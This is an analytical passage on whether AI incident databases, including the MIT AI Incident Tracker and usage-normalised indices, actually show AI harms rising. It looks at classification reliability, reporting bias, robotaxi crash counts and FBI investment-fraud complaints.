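A single incident total can combine falling and rising harms. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker had classified 1,600 of them. When the tracker came out in April 2025, the AI Incident Database explained that a language model first summarises the reports on an incident and assigns categories. The model then rates the severity of each harm from that summary alone, because commentary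 in the original articles had led to mistakes.

Reports of malicious actors using AI have grown the most, rising eightfold since 2022, according to Booth, who cites the tracker's data. Incidents involving people's interaction with chatbots also rose, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* shows fraud and scams taking a larger share every year from 2021 to 2025, and failures caused by a lack of capability taking a smaller one. If those shares are right, much of the growth comes from people misusing systems that work, so it is weak evidence of whether the systems have become less reliable.

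Some of these categories are small or overlap. An earlier version of the data described in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) has 567 incidents under malicious actors and 196 under misinformation, but only 42 under human-computer interaction. Disinformation campaigns can count under malicious actors, and the model assigns each incident to only one category. Moving 50 incidents from misinformation to malicious actors would shrink the misinformation category by a quarter and enlarge the malicious actors category by 9%. Part of the apparent fall in misinformation could come from how the model classifies such incidents.

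The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a first validation, in which two experts classified 10 incidents independently and then agreed on final answers. MIT compared those answers with the output of eight language models. Several models matched the final answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other. However, the experts' kappa on severity was only 0.31, even on a version of the measure that gives partial credit for close ratings, so a model could match that level of agreement without rating severity reliably.

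The sample is also tiny, so for most categories one changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points. MIT improved its instructions for the EU risk categories using the same 10 incidents it then tested them on, so the final scores are probably too favourable. It plans a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing.

For several kinds of harm, the number of incidents causing at least moderate harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. But the database's first-published total rose by 89% over the same period, so the increase doesn't suggest that the average incident became more serious.

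MIT also intends to reclassify the entire database with a new model and revised instructions, which could change every trend in this section of the tracker at once. The old labels already exist for the same incidents, so MIT could provide dual coding with almost no extra work by publishing both sets.

### Incidents compared with usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to estimate harm per use for advanced AI as a whole. Their incident index averages the growth of four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. Their usage index combines numbers of users, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions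 that left out one or two series.

Leaving out individual series tests whether any one of them drives the result, but not whether they share a bias. Usage has grown 19-fold, but a small editorial team can't add 19 times as many entries, and courts and newspapers have limited capacity too. The ratio of recorded incidents to usage could therefore fall a long way without AI becoming any safer. Trout and colleagues (Trout works for a company that insures AI) list underreporting among the weaknesses of their analysis and call their conclusion directional, not definitive.

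Trout and colleagues' closest like-for-like comparison uses only OpenAI's data. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only 12.5%. Harm per message could have fallen further if detection improved. Even so, they think the most serious incidents are becoming more severe.

### Does a stable bias cancel out?

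A defender of the incident databases can reply that a trend doesn't require a complete count. If a database always captures 5% of events, its total will double when the number of events doubles. Mengesha and colleagues use this argument to support comparing periods rather than relying on absolute numbers, provided the measurement method stays fixed.

Redefinition is unlikely to explain all of the rise in recorded AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's yearly total roughly quadrupled from 2022 to 2025. A wider definition could produce that increase alone only if the old definition had excluded about three quarters of the events the new one includes. Even the 1993 change to the AIDS definition, which was much broader, only about doubled the number of AIDS cases counted.

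Several smaller changes can together produce a rise that one alone can't. If press interest doubled the share of events captured, editors split events into 50% more entries, and a looser reading of the rules admitted 30% more events, the count would rise 3.9-fold with no increase in harm. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the database's coverage depends on few people. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors. When one of them searches a new region, as Atherton did for Kosovo, the bias in coverage changes.

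A change in coverage can mislead more when the existing count is less complete. Better coverage can raise a source's total by at most 11% if it already captures 90% of events, but the total could rise a hundredfold if it captures only 1%. The stable-bias argument is therefore safest for harms that companies must report and are unlikely to miss.

The evidence of a rise is much weaker for self-harm involving chatbots. Before the first lawsuits, few families or journalists would have thought to look through a dead person's chat history, so the share of cases that became known has presumably grown. Wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match are somewhat better documented, but the sources disagree. Mengesha and colleagues found six matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2022, covering six arrests, and six for 2024, covering between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties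 Union documented two cases in each of those years. Mengesha and colleagues did not classify the trend.

For discrimination, the bias may instead make harms appear to fall. A credit-scoring system that quietly penalises some neighbourhoods rarely makes the news, and editors may see fewer such stories once journalists move on to deepfakes. The stable-bias argument used to show that scams are rising would also show that discrimination fell in 2025, and neither conclusion is safe without another source.

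### Two harms counted outside the news

The 2025 rule change barely affected Jang's totals for robotaxi crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. Those totals average about 2.5 a month from July 2021 to December 2024 and about 11 a month from January 2025 to August 2026. Such crashes have clearly become more common, though probably rarer per mile. The increase doesn't measure robotaxis' net effect on road safety, because human drivers would otherwise have made some of those trips and might also have crashed.

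The trend in investment fraud is harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues report that complaints to the FBI's complaint centre rose by about 50%, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. These figures don't depend on how anyone defines an AI incident, and they suggest that this kind of fraud is growing. But in older surveys, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud reported it to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 7.3%, it would account for all the extra complaints without any increase in fraud.

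The totals also don't show how much of the fraud involved AI. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI, and it counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, or 6%. The true share is probably higher, since victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. There is no matching figure for 2024, and the FBI publishes each year's data the following April, so the first comparison will be possible in April 2027. By then more victims may recognise deepfakes, which would raise the number of complaints mentioning AI even if scammers used it no more than before.
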